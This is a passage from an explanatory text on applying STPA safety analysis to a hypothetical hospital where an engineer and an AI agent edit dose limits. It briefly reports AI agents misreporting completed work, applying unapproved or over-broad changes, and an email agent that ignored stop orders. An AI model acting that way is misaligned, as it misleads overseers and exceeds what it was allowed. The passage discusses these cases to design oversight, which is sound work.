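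An earlier remedy was to search the finished list of unsafe actions for conflicts. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) tried this on three driver-assistance systems and found conflicts that would have prevented the systems from working together successfully. Because the search starts from actions already on the list, it could miss two actions that looked acceptable separately but were unsafe together.

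### Nine forms of collaboration

Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends STPA to several controllers working together, in a method called STPA-Teaming. The thesis starts from human teams, whose members establish roles, transfer authority and help one another close control loops. Designers increasingly want people and machines to work this way. Kopeikin and colleagues categorised 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace and found that systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already flying, though they warn that the sample does not represent all systems.

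They distinguish nine collaborative dynamics. The hospital examples in the table are arrangements that the hospital has or could easily adopt.

| Dynamic | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers' beliefs agree where they need to | The engineer and the agent have the same change in mind when they speak of "the last change" |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers adjust to each other without one commanding the other | The engineer warns the pharmacist before lowering a limit that many wards rely on |
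| Mutually closed loops | One controller acts and another supplies part of the feedback, or the reverse | The pharmacist hears from wards that a limit is wrong, but only the engineer or the agent can correct it |
| Shared authority | Several controllers can act on the same thing | The engineer and the agent can both undo the last change |
| Transfer of authority | One controller passes a right to another | The outgoing engineer hands over the right to approve changes |
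| Changing authority | What a controller may do depends on the situation | The agent may not apply changes during a freeze |
| Changing hierarchy | Who directs whom depends on the situation | In an emergency the pharmacist starts giving the engineer orders |
| Changing membership | Controllers join or leave | A second agent helps with a large revision of the guidance |
| Changing connectivity | Links between controllers come and go | The chat service fails, so the agent can reach the software but not the engineer |

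The changing dynamics are easy to overlook because a control structure shows the system at one moment. An analyst could draw the hospital's control structure twice, once for an ordinary day and once for a freeze, and compare the arrows. Kopeikin builds all nine dynamics into the diagram, so the analyst has to consider them in the later steps.

Kopeikin and colleagues also describe how an interaction is structured, along seven dimensions such as hierarchy, information exchange and whether the controllers were designed together or "meet in the field". Here the hierarchy depends on the action. The engineer supervises the agent when approving changes, but the two are peers when undoing them, because either can act without the other. An analyst who thinks of the engineer only as the agent's supervisor would probably not look for problems in how changes are undone.

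### Counting the combinations

An unsafe combination is a set of actions by several controllers that are hazardous together, even if each is acceptable alone. To search for these combinations systematically, the analyst lists every way the controllers could give or withhold their actions. If *N* controllers can each give the same *M* actions, there are *N* × *M* yes-or-no choices and therefore 2^(*N* × *M*) combinations. For example, two controllers with two actions each have 2^4 = 16 combinations.

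The engineer and the agent are such a pair. Suppose that on Monday one of them lowered the limit for drug A in infants from 20 mg to 10 mg, as new guidance required. On Tuesday, a misplaced decimal point raised the limit for drug B in adults from the correct 10 mg to 100 mg. Either party can undo the last change, which is now Tuesday's, and either can apply a new change that sets drug B back to 10 mg. The table groups the sixteen combinations by how many parties take each action, with each result assessed after both parties have finished.

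| Who undoes the last change | Who applies the corrected limit | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | 1 | H-1: Tuesday's error remains |
| Neither | One or both | 3 | Safe |
| One | Neither | 2 | Safe |
| Both | Neither | 1 | H-1: Monday's change is gone too |
| One | One | 4 | H-1 if the undo comes last, because it removes the corrected limit |
| One | Both | 2 | Safe |
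| Both | One | 2 | H-1 if both undo before anyone applies the corrected limit |
| Both | Both | 1 | H-1 in three of the six possible orders |

Two combinations are hazardous in any order, seven are safe, and the safety of the other seven depends on the order. An error can return when one party undoes it and the other corrects it. If the agent applies the corrected limit and the engineer then undoes "the last change", the engineer removes the correction and restores the error.

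These verdicts apply to one context only. If Tuesday's change had been valid, doing nothing would have been right and undoing the change would have been hazardous. The analyst therefore has sixteen combinations to consider and has to find the contexts that would make each one unsafe.

Timing needs a second list, for which Kopeikin and colleagues compare the start and end of one controller's action with the start and end of another's. The four possible pairs are start before start, start before end, end before start and end before end. There are eight when both ways of dividing two actions between two controllers are counted. Only the order matters for an action that happens all at once, such as undoing a change. The start and end have to be considered separately for an action that lasts, such as the pharmacist's freeze, provided the hospital gives somebody the power to lift it. If the freeze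 ends before the engineer has undone a faulty change, doctors can again order too much [H-1]. If the pharmacist starts the freeze after the engineer has undone the change, it blocks legitimate orders for no reason [H-2].

### Keeping the list manageable

Three controllers with four actions each have 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, before counting any timing pairs. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that the growing complexity of distributed systems exposes a fundamental limitation of STPA, and numbers like this help explain the concern. Kopeikin's algorithm uses abstraction to manage the growth in combinations and automates part of the search. A small team can apply the same kind of abstraction by hand.

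For the hospital, the three controllers could be the engineer, the agent and the pharmacist, and the four actions could be approving, applying, undoing and freezing. Most of the 4,096 combinations are impossible, because the pharmacist can only freeze, the agent can only apply and undo, and the engineer can do everything except freeze. This leaves six pairings of controller and action, and so 2^6 = 64 combinations. The analyst should remove only what a controller is technically unable to do. An unapproved change by the agent has to stay on the list, because the agent is able to make one even though the procedure forbids it.

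The analyst next treats the three controllers as a single team and considers only which of the four actions the team gives. This leaves 2^4 = 16 combinations, some of which are enough to show whether the result is hazardous. For example, if a limit is too high and the team does not undo the change, apply a corrected limit or freeze ordering, the result is hazardous no matter who should have acted. The analyst needs more detail only where the result depends on how many parties act. Applying and undoing can each involve nobody, one party or both, while approving and freezing either happen or don't, so there are at most 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cases. The table above used the same shortcut to fit sixteen combinations into eight rows.

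The shortcut is sound only if the controllers are interchangeable. If the agent can undo a change in a second but the engineer needs ten minutes to log in, a faulty limit stays in force much longer when the engineer has to undo it, so the analyst has to examine the two cases separately. Pruning also only partly resolves the worry about complexity, because it reduces the number of combinations but still leaves the analyst to identify the contexts, and there is no formula for listing them all.

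### A gap, an overlap and a mismatch

Kopeikin's procedure covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Because the hospital can undo changes, the same error can produce both a gap and an overlap.

Suppose the engineer notices Tuesday's change in the log and writes in the chat that the limit for drug B is wrong. The engineer expects the agent to undo the change, because the agent made it. The agent does nothing, because the engineer has evidently found the problem and hasn't assigned it a task. The analyst would write:

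*The engineer does not undo the last change, and the agent does not undo the last change, when that change set a limit above the approved maximum. [H-1]*

Either omission would be harmless if the other party acted. Leveson and Thomas warn that responsibility can become diffused in this way when controllers work in parallel without interacting. They also see a benefit in the arrangement, because anyone who notices danger can act immediately, without going through a chain of command. In the hospital, the gap could last for days, because a limit that is too high sets off no alerts and the engineer considers the matter closed.

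An analyst using ordinary STPA would probably find this gap, because the worst-case rule requires listing the engineer's omission even though the agent might step in. The overlap is harder to find this way because each party is doing what it should.

At 3:02 p.m. the engineer undoes the last change, and the limit for drug B returns to 10 mg. At 3:03 the agent does the same. By now the last change is Monday's, so the limit for drug A in infants goes back from 10 mg to 20 mg, and doctors can order twice the approved maximum. The analyst would write:

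*The engineer undoes the last change, and the agent undoes the last change, when only the most recent change is faulty. [H-1]*

The two commands are identical, but the engineer's command changed what the agent's would do. The engineer and the agent each receive a confirmation from the software, and both have good reason to think the error is gone. They are right, but the confirmations do not mention drug A. Anyone who checked the log would see two undos a minute apart.

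A mismatch occurs when one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues observe in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper, that such mismatches are becoming more common as machines take over functions from people. Their example is an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. The mode is meant to help with control problems that researchers had identified in the transition from forward to vertical flight. But depending on how it engages, the pilot may have to check the displays and the automation frequently to keep the flight safe.

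Monitoring of this kind is an extra task for the responsible party, and it is easy to leave out of a control structure. The hospital's engineer is responsible for the limits, but the agent can change them. The engineer can read the change log, but no procedure specifies when to do so. If the analyst adds "check the log" as an action, there is another unsafe combination, in which the agent applies a change that differs from the one the engineer approved and the engineer does not check the log [H-1, H-2].

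### Handing authority over

Gaps and overlaps also occur when authority passes from one party to another. McDermott and Folds treat such transfers as something to model in their own right. At the hospital this happens at least at every shift change, when the right to approve changes passes from one engineer to the next. A complete handover has three steps:

1. Offer: the outgoing engineer says what authority is on offer and what is unfinished, such as a change that has approval but is not yet in the table.
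2. Acceptance: the incoming engineer says "I have it".
3. Confirmation: the outgoing engineer acknowledges this and stops approving changes.

These steps take time, and what happens in between depends on when the outgoing engineer gives up the authority to approve changes. If that happens at the offer, nobody can approve changes until the incoming engineer accepts, which leaves a gap. If the outgoing engineer keeps the authority until the acceptance arrives, the two engineers' authority overlaps briefly, and both can approve changes. The gap and the overlap are two of the timing pairs from above.

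Whether a brief overlap in authority is better than a brief gap depends on the action. It does no harm if two pharmacists can freeze ordering for a minute, but it might matter a great deal if nobody can. A gap is probably better for undoing changes, since two parties with that power can remove a valid change, while a minute's gap leaves a faulty limit in force for only a minute longer. The team should therefore set the rule separately for each action.

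Lost messages make these intervals longer:

| What goes wrong | Outgoing engineer | Incoming engineer | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer does not arrive | Has let go on making the offer | Does not know that the shift has started | Nobody |
| The acceptance does not arrive | Holds on and keeps approving changes | Has started approving changes | Both |
| The confirmation does not arrive | Has stopped | Waits for the confirmation before acting | Nobody |

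Adding another acknowledgement would not solve the problem, because that message can also be lost. The hospital has to decide what each engineer should do when no answer comes.

The agent also needs to know who is on duty. Suppose the outgoing engineer approves a change at 7:55 and the agent applies it at 8:10. The incoming engineer has never seen the change but is now responsible for it. If the committee published new guidance at 8:00, the change may also be out of date. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which a plan stops serving the mission between the operator's approval and the drones' execution of it. This happens partly because the design lets operators approve plans well in advance, and partly because the system cannot detect that an approved plan is no longer valid. They leave open which controller should check that a command is still appropriate when time passes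 between approval and execution, and the hospital needs to decide this too.

Even if all the messages arrive, people can be unsure what kind of message they have received. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) examines a Norwegian certification course in which operators managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles, assigning missions and handling the vehicles. Operators occasionally could not tell whether a command was an order or a remark from a peer, particularly while switching roles, and this contributed to delays. The hospital's agent could face the same ambiguity if the outgoing engineer writes "I'd leave drug B alone for now" at 8:01, because a minute or two earlier the same message would have been an instruction from the person in charge.

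When the engineer decides to take over a revision from the agent, the agent may report that it has stopped even though it is halfway through a change to forty limits. The engineer needs independent confirmation, which here would be a change log that shows no new entries and shows which limits the agent has already updated. Without that, the engineer could start work on a table that is still changing.

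### The coordination checklist

In his 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Kip Johnson (not the lead author of the drone study) argues that when decisions depend on one another, safety results partly from coordination, which existing methods gave analysts little help in examining. His extension, STPA-Coordination, adds steps for finding how coordination can lead to unsafe control. It guides the analyst with four cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements.

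Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that coordination differs from communication. The hospital's engineer and agent exchange messages all day but have never settled who undoes a faulty change. A rule that only the engineer undoes changes would coordinate them on this point without any exchange of messages.

Stensrud and colleagues applied all nine elements to the drone course and singled out five in their discussion. These five work well as a checklist for the hospital, and the questions in the table adapt them to its engineer, agent and pharmacist.

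| Element | Question | What the hospital finds |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can each party tell an order from a suggestion? | The agent receives both as text in the same chat |
| Communication | Does the message reach the right party, and does it stand out? | A request for approval can get lost among routine progress messages |
| Feedback | Does each party learn what the other has done? | Neither the engineer nor the agent gets a notice when the other undoes a change |
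| Predictability | Can each party foresee what the other will do next? | The engineer cannot tell whether the agent will undo its own mistakes unprompted |
| Common understanding | Do the parties mean the same thing by the same words? | "The last change" may refer to different changes a minute apart |

The communication question covers too many messages as well as too few. In the drone course, automatic alerts such as "new detection" were effective, but they sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late. On predictability, automation can behave as designed and still be hard to work with. The fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its link or its battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensors the system would prioritise and whether it would continue with a task.

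The same problem often appears in several rows. The overlap in the hospital involves feedback, because neither party learns that the other has undone a change, and common understanding, because they are no longer referring to the same change. Stensrud and colleagues likewise report that the coordination hazards they found often involved several elements. The analyst should therefore not spend long deciding which row a finding belongs to.

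The two extensions differ mainly in where the analyst starts. In STPA-Teaming, the analyst starts with the actions, generates combinations of them, decides which are hazardous, and then uses the nine dynamics to explain how the hazardous ones could occur. In STPA-Coordination, the analyst starts with the relationship between the parties and looks for what is missing from it. The relationship can be between equals or vertical, between a supervisor and a subordinate. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach* (Pennington, 2024) applied the method to human pilots with AI wingmen, and *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) applied it to a vertical relationship in an autonomous satellite system. Johnson also developed a version for investigating accidents and tried it on a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving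 a Patriot missile.

The hospital could reasonably use both enumeration and the checklist. Enumeration suits the engineer and the agent, who share two actions and can interfere with each other in ways that are hard to see without a list. The engineer and the pharmacist share none, so a conversation guided by the checklist may be enough at first. A full analysis with the checklist can take a long time, though. Pennington and colleagues needed 54 hours to model one in software. The checklist's questions are also open, and a team that is satisfied with its arrangements can answer "yes" to all of them. This is harder with an enumerated combination, because the team has to say what the dose-limit table would contain afterwards.

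## Finding why a person misreads an AI agent

The hospital's list of unsafe actions includes E-2, in which the engineer approves a change that contradicts the guidance, but it doesn't explain why a competent engineer would do that. Suppose the hospital keeps a test copy of the dose-limit table, where the agent can try changes without affecting anyone. The agent proposes raising the limit for drug C from 5 mg to 500 mg for a few minutes, to check that the prescribing software picks up new limits immediately. The engineer approves because they believe the agent is working on the test copy. It is actually working on the live table, so doctors can order a hundred times the approved maximum until the agent changes the limit back [H-1].

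An account like this is a loss scenario, which STPA's fourth step produces. Writing one is fairly easy, but it is harder to find the other scenarios and to trace a false belief back to something the hospital can change.

### Four classes of loss scenario

Analysts write unsafe control actions in a fixed sentence form, but some users of the method found that writing scenarios felt ad hoc by comparison. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives scenarios fixed forms too, in four classes, one for each part of the control loop. The table shows the classes for an action that a controller should not have given.

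| Class | General form | The engineer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Controller behaviour | The controller receives correct information about the context and gives the action anyway | The request says "live table", and the engineer approves it |
| Feedback path | The context is real, but the information reaching the controller does not adequately show it | The agent is working on the live table, but the request says only "dose-limit table" |
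| Control path | The controller does not give the action, but the controlled process receives it | The engineer has not answered, but the chat service delivers an old approval late and attaches it to this request |
| Process behaviour | The controlled process does not receive the action, but behaves as if it had | No approval arrives, and the agent applies the change anyway |

For the control-path and process-behaviour classes, the analyst assumes that the engineer did the right thing and looks for ways the same harm could still occur. An analyst who only asks why the engineer made a mistake will miss both classes.

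When an action is needed, the scenarios describe how it can fail even though someone gives it. If a person orders an agent to stop and the order doesn't reach it in time, that is a control-path scenario. If the order arrives but has no effect, that is a process-behaviour scenario. Summer Yue's three orders to her email agent probably belong to one of these classes. A faster channel would help only in the first case.

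The four classes were already in the *STPA Handbook*. Thomas adds the sentence forms and an order of work. The analyst writes all four scenarios in general terms and looks for broad solutions, and only then works out detailed causes and solutions. Some problems are solved at the general stage. If the prescribing software put the name of the table on every request, the hospital might not need to know every reason an agent would leave it out.

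To find detailed causes, the analyst can ask people who know the system. Thomas says this took experts less than 15 minutes in one real project. He also uses the Mars Polar Lander to show how to reason backwards through a component that has not failed. In the feedback-path scenario, the computer receives a touchdown signal while the lander is in the air. If the sensor is working to specification, it has detected vibration above some threshold. The experts then need to consider only what could shake the legs before landing, such as unfolding them or opening the parachute.

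The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the engineer sees a request that mentions "the dose-limit table", as it would if the agent used one name for both the test table and the live table. The analyst then asks when the agent could be working on the live table while the engineer expects a test. This could happen if the agent finished its tests at noon and continued the same task, in the same chat, on the live table.

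Thomas reports that in every application so far, the procedure has found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, including flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. He developed the procedure himself, and many of the applications are MIT theses or projects he took part in. He acknowledges that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform.

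A person's misreading of an agent can belong to the controller-behaviour class or the feedback-path class. A controller-behaviour scenario assumes only that one input was correct, so other inputs may contradict it. For example, the request could contain "live table" while the agent's last message reads "still testing". Here the analyst records only that the engineer believed the message over the request. The analyst examines the source of the misleading message under the feedback path.

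### How a person comes to hold a false belief

Standard STPA has analysts look for the conditions behind a human error, but gives them little help in understanding why people behave as they do. In *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 MIT thesis, France notes that none of several earlier attempts to fill this gap was both widely accepted and easy to use. One of these was Thornberry's *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014). France's extension aims to show why an unsafe action may have looked appropriate to the person at the time.

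The extension divides what happens inside a human controller into three parts: updating a mental model with new information, the mental model itself, and choosing an action based on it. The mental model contains the person's beliefs about the state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment. An analyst starts with the unsafe action and works backwards, asking how the person chose it, which beliefs made it look right, and how the person came to hold them.

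A belief about a process's state (its current condition, including its mode) is easy to confuse with a belief about its behaviour (what it will do in given circumstances). *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with automated parking, which Thomas and France studied with General Motors. The unsafe action is that the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and its computer does not react to an obstacle.

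| Kind of belief | What the driver may wrongly believe |
|---|---|
| State | The parking system is on, when it is off |
| Behaviour | The system is reacting properly and will brake by itself |
| Environment | There is no obstacle, or the obstacle is not in the car's path |

A driver can be wrong about whether the system is on even when the equipment has no fault. In another of Thomas's scenarios, the driver briefly grabs the steering wheel and doesn't notice that this switches the system off. The driver then fails to steer, believing the car is doing it.

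People often form false beliefs about how a product behaves from its name. Volvo once had to explain that City Safety, standard on its XC60, did not include pedestrian detection, which was a separate package costing $3,000. Thomas adds that even with the package, the car would most likely not have stopped in this case, because the driver was accelerating. A driver could know that the car had automatic braking and could detect pedestrians, and still be wrong about what it would do.

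The way a control looks or feels can also support a false belief. A monostable gear shifter springs back to the same position after each use, so its position does not show which gear the car is in. The American road safety regulator found that one such shifter gave drivers poor tactile and visual feedback. The unsafe action is getting out of a car that is not in park. The Audi A8 had a similar shifter, but its software applied the parking brake if the driver got out, which protected the driver but did not correct the false belief.

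#### Air France 447

France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, demonstrated the extension on pitch control during stall recovery, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447*, the aircraft was intact when it hit the water, and all 228 people on board died.

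An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. On flight 447, the pilot flying mostly held the nose up. Described only like that, it is a baffling error. But ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and the flight controls had changed to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. These facts suggest candidates for each part of the extension, although nobody can now check what the pilots believed:

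- On state, a pilot without reliable airspeed could believe that the aircraft was flying too fast and not that it had stalled.
- On behaviour, a pilot could believe that the controls would prevent a stall however hard anyone pulled. That was true in the normal mode.
- On the environment, a pilot might not have realised that ice was the reason for the strange readings.
- On how the beliefs formed, the stall warning went silent when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid. It could come back when the nose went down, so the correct action set off the alarm and the wrong one silenced it.

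The last of these is particularly relevant to agents, because a person can pay close attention to feedback and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Extra training in stall recovery would help only a pilot who had recognised the stall.

Thomas also traces how the pilot flying Asiana 214 misread the autothrottle. The pilot assumed that both flight directors were off, which led to a false belief about the autothrottle's state (that it was no longer in hold mode) and then to one about its behaviour (that it would add power by itself). Each step suggests a different fix. The analysis produced 25 recommendations, including making the autothrottle's wake-up function work in hold mode too, finding a way to confirm callouts, and teaching pilots the function's limits. Thomas did not find most of the 25 among the recommendations of the official American investigation.

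#### The engineer and the test copy

The same questions apply to the hospital engineer who approved a limit of 500 mg.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| How did the engineer choose to approve? | Odd values are normal in a test, so a quick look is enough |
| What did the engineer believe about the agent's state? | It is connected to the test copy |
| What did the engineer believe about its behaviour? | It will say so before it moves to the live table |
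| What did the engineer believe about the environment? | No doctor's order depends on this limit |
| How did the engineer come to believe this? | The engineer told the agent that morning to start on the test copy, and nothing since has contradicted it |

The choice in the first row is reasonable if the beliefs are true, so telling the engineer to be more careful would be a weak remedy. The hospital could instead change what the engineer sees, or prevent the agent from reaching the live table during a test.

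Thomas warns that identifying a false belief is usually not enough, because the analyst also needs to know how it arose. His 2024 procedure lists ways in which updating can go wrong, and they resemble the four types of unsafe control action. For the belief "the agent is on the test copy", they could look like this:

| Flaw in the update | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| The person never updates the belief | The request does not name a table |
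| The belief is a default from before any information arrived | The engineer assumes that every new task starts on the test copy |
| Information leads to a wrong update | The agent writes "tests running normally" about an automatic check of the live table |
| The update comes too late | The change log shows which table changed, but only after the approval |
| Updating stops too soon | The engineer checked the connection at nine and did not look again |
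| Updating continues too long | A status panel for the test copy keeps refreshing after the agent has moved on, and looks current |

A team can easily settle on the first explanation that fits. But if the request already names the table and the engineer still relies on a check from nine o'clock, naming the table has not solved the problem.

A person can also make the wrong choice while holding a correct belief. An engineer might know that the agent is on the live table but reason that nobody will order drug C in the next five minutes. Or the engineer might see no other way to find out whether new limits take effect. Better feedback about the table would not help in either case, which is why the extension keeps the choice separate from the beliefs.

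#### People who are not at the screen

Somebody other than the engineer gave both tables the same name, and that person also had beliefs, perhaps that only specialists would ever use the test copy. For this reason, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) extends France's work to managers and organisations. The thesis offers scenario templates for analysts with little training in human factors and demonstrates them on the American system for over-the-counter laboratory tests.

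One of Harrington's examples resembles the invented hospital. In a Tennessee hospital in 2017, a nurse gave a patient vecuronium instead of the sedative Versed before a scan, and the patient died. The unit was severely understaffed, and the nurse was a "floater" who moved between departments and had less radiology experience than a specialist. The medication cabinet had been through a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had given the same attention to the conditions in which the nurse used the cabinet. Prosecutors charged the nurse, while the managers responsible for those conditions faced less scrutiny.

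Harrington also notes that a system that passes usability tests can become unsafe through decisions a hospital makes when installing it, such as approving an incorrect menu of laboratory tests. For an AI agent, those decisions would include which accounts it uses, how its messages look, and who is on call. The analyst can treat the manager who makes them as another controller and ask the same questions about that manager's beliefs. According to Harrington, being human has not enabled engineers to spot such problems, though they often think it does.

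### Five ways to misread an agent

The three kinds of belief apply to any process. An agent needs a finer division, because it acts on beliefs of its own and can explain itself in fluent prose. A person can be wrong about five things:

| What the person gets wrong | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | The engineer believes that it updated all forty limits, but it updated thirty |
| What it is doing | The engineer believes that it is on the test copy |
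| Why it is doing it | The engineer takes the 500 mg limit for new guidance, when the agent is testing the software |
| What it will do next | The engineer expects it to restore the old limit, but it moves on to another drug |
| What it treats as permitted | The engineer meant one approval for one change, but the agent applies it to the whole batch |

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older division of situation awareness, used in research on teams, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen. The first two rows of the table are failures of perception, the third is a failure of understanding, and the fourth is a failure of projection. The fifth row has no obvious level, but a control-loop analysis needs it because the agent's process model includes what the agent treats as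 permitted, and the engineer can be wrong about this even when they know exactly what the agent has done so far.

Lou and colleagues also name three uncertainties that make agents harder to read than earlier software. One is the course of action, because an agent can change its plan halfway through. An engineer who read the plan at the start may therefore accurately remember a plan that no longer applies. Another is the output, because an agent can produce a coherent account with little evidence behind it. This affects any belief based on the agent's explanation, especially about why it did something.

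Finally, an agent's behaviour can change between sessions because the supplier updates the model, someone edits its standing instructions or gives it another tool, or its memory leads it to weigh information differently. What the engineer has learned about the agent can therefore go out of date without any sign on the screen, whereas a pilot who has learned an autothrottle's rules can go on relying on them.

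One misreading often leads to another. If the engineer mistakes the 500 mg limit for new guidance, they will expect the agent to leave it in place, and may later "correct" the table when the agent lowers the limit again. Yue seems to have been wrong about what her agent treated as permitted, and so about what it would do next. The analyst should look for the earliest false belief, since correcting a later one may not fix the cause.

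Lou and colleagues argue that repeated exchanges between a person and an agent can widen such differences instead of resolving them. This could happen at the hospital. The engineer asks, "Is the table ready?" and the agent answers that it is. The engineer asks for one more check, and the agent reports that the check passed. Both answers are true of the live table, but each makes the engineer more confident about the test copy. Their commentary offers no new data, so it gives analysts a problem to look for but doesn't show how common it is.

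### Two decision loops side by side

So far the analysis has started from the person, but it can also start from the moments when information passes between person and machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for doing this early in a design. It builds on work by LaMonica and colleagues, who described a human and a machine as each going through a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The two loops may run at very different speeds, and they meet wherever an action in one becomes an observation in the other.

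The method has five steps. The analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes, marks every point where something passes between the lanes, and goes through a general list of what could go wrong at each point. The analyst then restates each general problem in terms of the particular system and traces it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The paper provides six questions to ask about output from a machine to a person. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the description of a change that the hospital's agent sends the engineer.

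| Property | Question about the output | Applied to the agent's description |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output for a given kind of input? | How often does the description match the change, for adults and for infants separately? |
| Bias | Is there a pattern in the unacceptable outputs? | Does it tend to leave out side effects on other limits? |
| Variability | Does the same input produce the same output each time? | Does the agent describe one change in two ways if asked twice? |
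| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change in the input? | Does a new footnote in the guidance lead to a completely different proposal? |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | Does the description separate what the agent checked from what it assumed? |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of what the design covers? | What happens when guidance for a new kind of drug comes in an unfamiliar format? |

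The questions overlap, and Larwood and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. They refer to "acceptable" outputs because some systems have no single correct answer, so the analyst has to decide what is acceptable. This decision matters a great deal in the hospital, where the description of the change to drug C could be accurate, stable and the same every time, and still mislead the engineer because it does not name the table. The description fails the accuracy question only if someone has already decided that an acceptable description must name the table.

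#### The runway example

Larwood and colleagues test the method on a fictional airport, where an AI system recommends changes to the runway schedule. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency and a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to let it land earlier. In the fictional version, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it into the landing sequence, and the controller then either accepts the AI's recommendation or follows a different plan.

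The analysis focuses on when the recommendation reaches the controller. The recommended sequence might keep changing, be incomprehensible, or take so long to understand that it no longer saves time. The last two are problems of understanding, which none of the six questions directly covers, so the analyst needs to add them.

Tracing forward, Larwood and colleagues find two opposite outcomes. If the system keeps making recommendations the controller can't understand, the controller may start to ignore it even when it is right, which the paper calls disuse. Or the controller may accept a recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse, because the designers intended the controller to judge it. Tracing backwards, they find two possible causes, which are that the airport's data may lie at the edge of what the system was designed for, or that small changes in the input may be producing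 large changes in the sequence.

Later steps in a process can reduce or amplify such a problem. If a display showed a new sequence only when it was clearly better than the old one, small fluctuations in the data would not reach the controller. If another unstable program processed the sequence first, the controller might see more changes.

A supervisor's acceptance rate is hard to interpret because disuse and misuse can have the same cause. An engineer who approves 99 per cent of the agent's changes may be working with an excellent agent or may have stopped reading the changes. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. The hospital could do that, but would also need to know which changes were correct.

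The airport example shows how to use the method but does not test whether controllers would behave in either way. Larwood and colleagues intend the method to work alongside human factors and safety engineering. It fits well with the human-controller extension because the paired loops help the analyst find what reaches the engineer and what the engineer might do with it, while the extension covers the engineer's beliefs in between.

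### What is known about people supervising agents

An STPA team can list a scenario without evidence that it is common. But the hospital cannot guard equally well against every misreading, so it helps to know which ones researchers have observed. The evidence is uneven, and much of it concerns what agents send to people rather than what people then believe.

#### What the agent did

The evidence that people form false beliefs about an agent is strongest for beliefs about completed work. Yang and colleagues, who studied real programming sessions, and Smyth and colleagues, who ran a controlled test, both found that agents often give misleading accounts of the work they have completed. A person who has only the agent's account will therefore often be wrong about the work.

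Both studies measured misleading reports, but not whether those reports misled anyone. A developer who runs the code may discover the problem within a minute. The complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents* show that some users do find out, but only people who noticed a problem could complain. None of the three studies shows how many people relied on a false summary and never learned it was false.

#### What it is doing, and what it treats as permitted

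*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a field study, is the most direct source on beliefs that go out of date during a long task. It followed a small scientific team moving from occasional use of AI to a structured workflow with agents, and focused on four people in technical, scientific and computational roles. Between March and June 2026, the researchers held two group interviews and four individual ones, observed five working sessions and read selected chat transcripts. They also drew on a study of a machine-learning research team and on their own experience working with agents in a shared repository.

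Lindley and colleagues mainly argue that giving people and agents the same information does not give them the same basis for action. Goals, plans and roles stay in the repository while their meaning for the current work changes. They describe a cycle in which a team builds an understanding, acts on it, drifts apart and has to rebuild it. As an example of drift, the instruction "start on the test copy" can stay in the hospital's chat as a correct record of the morning long after it has stopped describing what the agent is doing.

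The scientific team used written specifications, shared files and structured rounds of questions to keep its work with agents consistent, which also helped its members understand one another. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group and did not count misreadings. The researchers used AI to help code the interviews and checked the results against the raw data. In one of the three settings, they were studying themselves. They call the cases illustrative and say nobody has yet tested the framework on new ones. The study therefore supports the claim that such drift happens in real work, but does not show how often it happens or how much harm it does.

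Research on conversation suggests one reason people misread AI agents. People normally make sure they have understood each other by acknowledging, asking and correcting. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models did this less than people when generating turns for existing dialogues. The models tended to proceed as if both sides already agreed. An engineer who gets no questions from an agent may therefore conclude that it has understood, when it would not have asked even if it hadn't. Sharma and colleagues (2026) also found that people give AI models infrequent and low-quality feedback.

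Most of the evidence on what an agent treats as permitted comes from individual incidents. Yue's account of her inbox is detailed and plausible, but it is one case, and she inferred the cause herself. The hospital's analysis should include the scenario because the consequences could be severe and we know how it can happen. Any estimate of how many engineers hold this kind of false belief would be guesswork.

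#### Accepting too much in review

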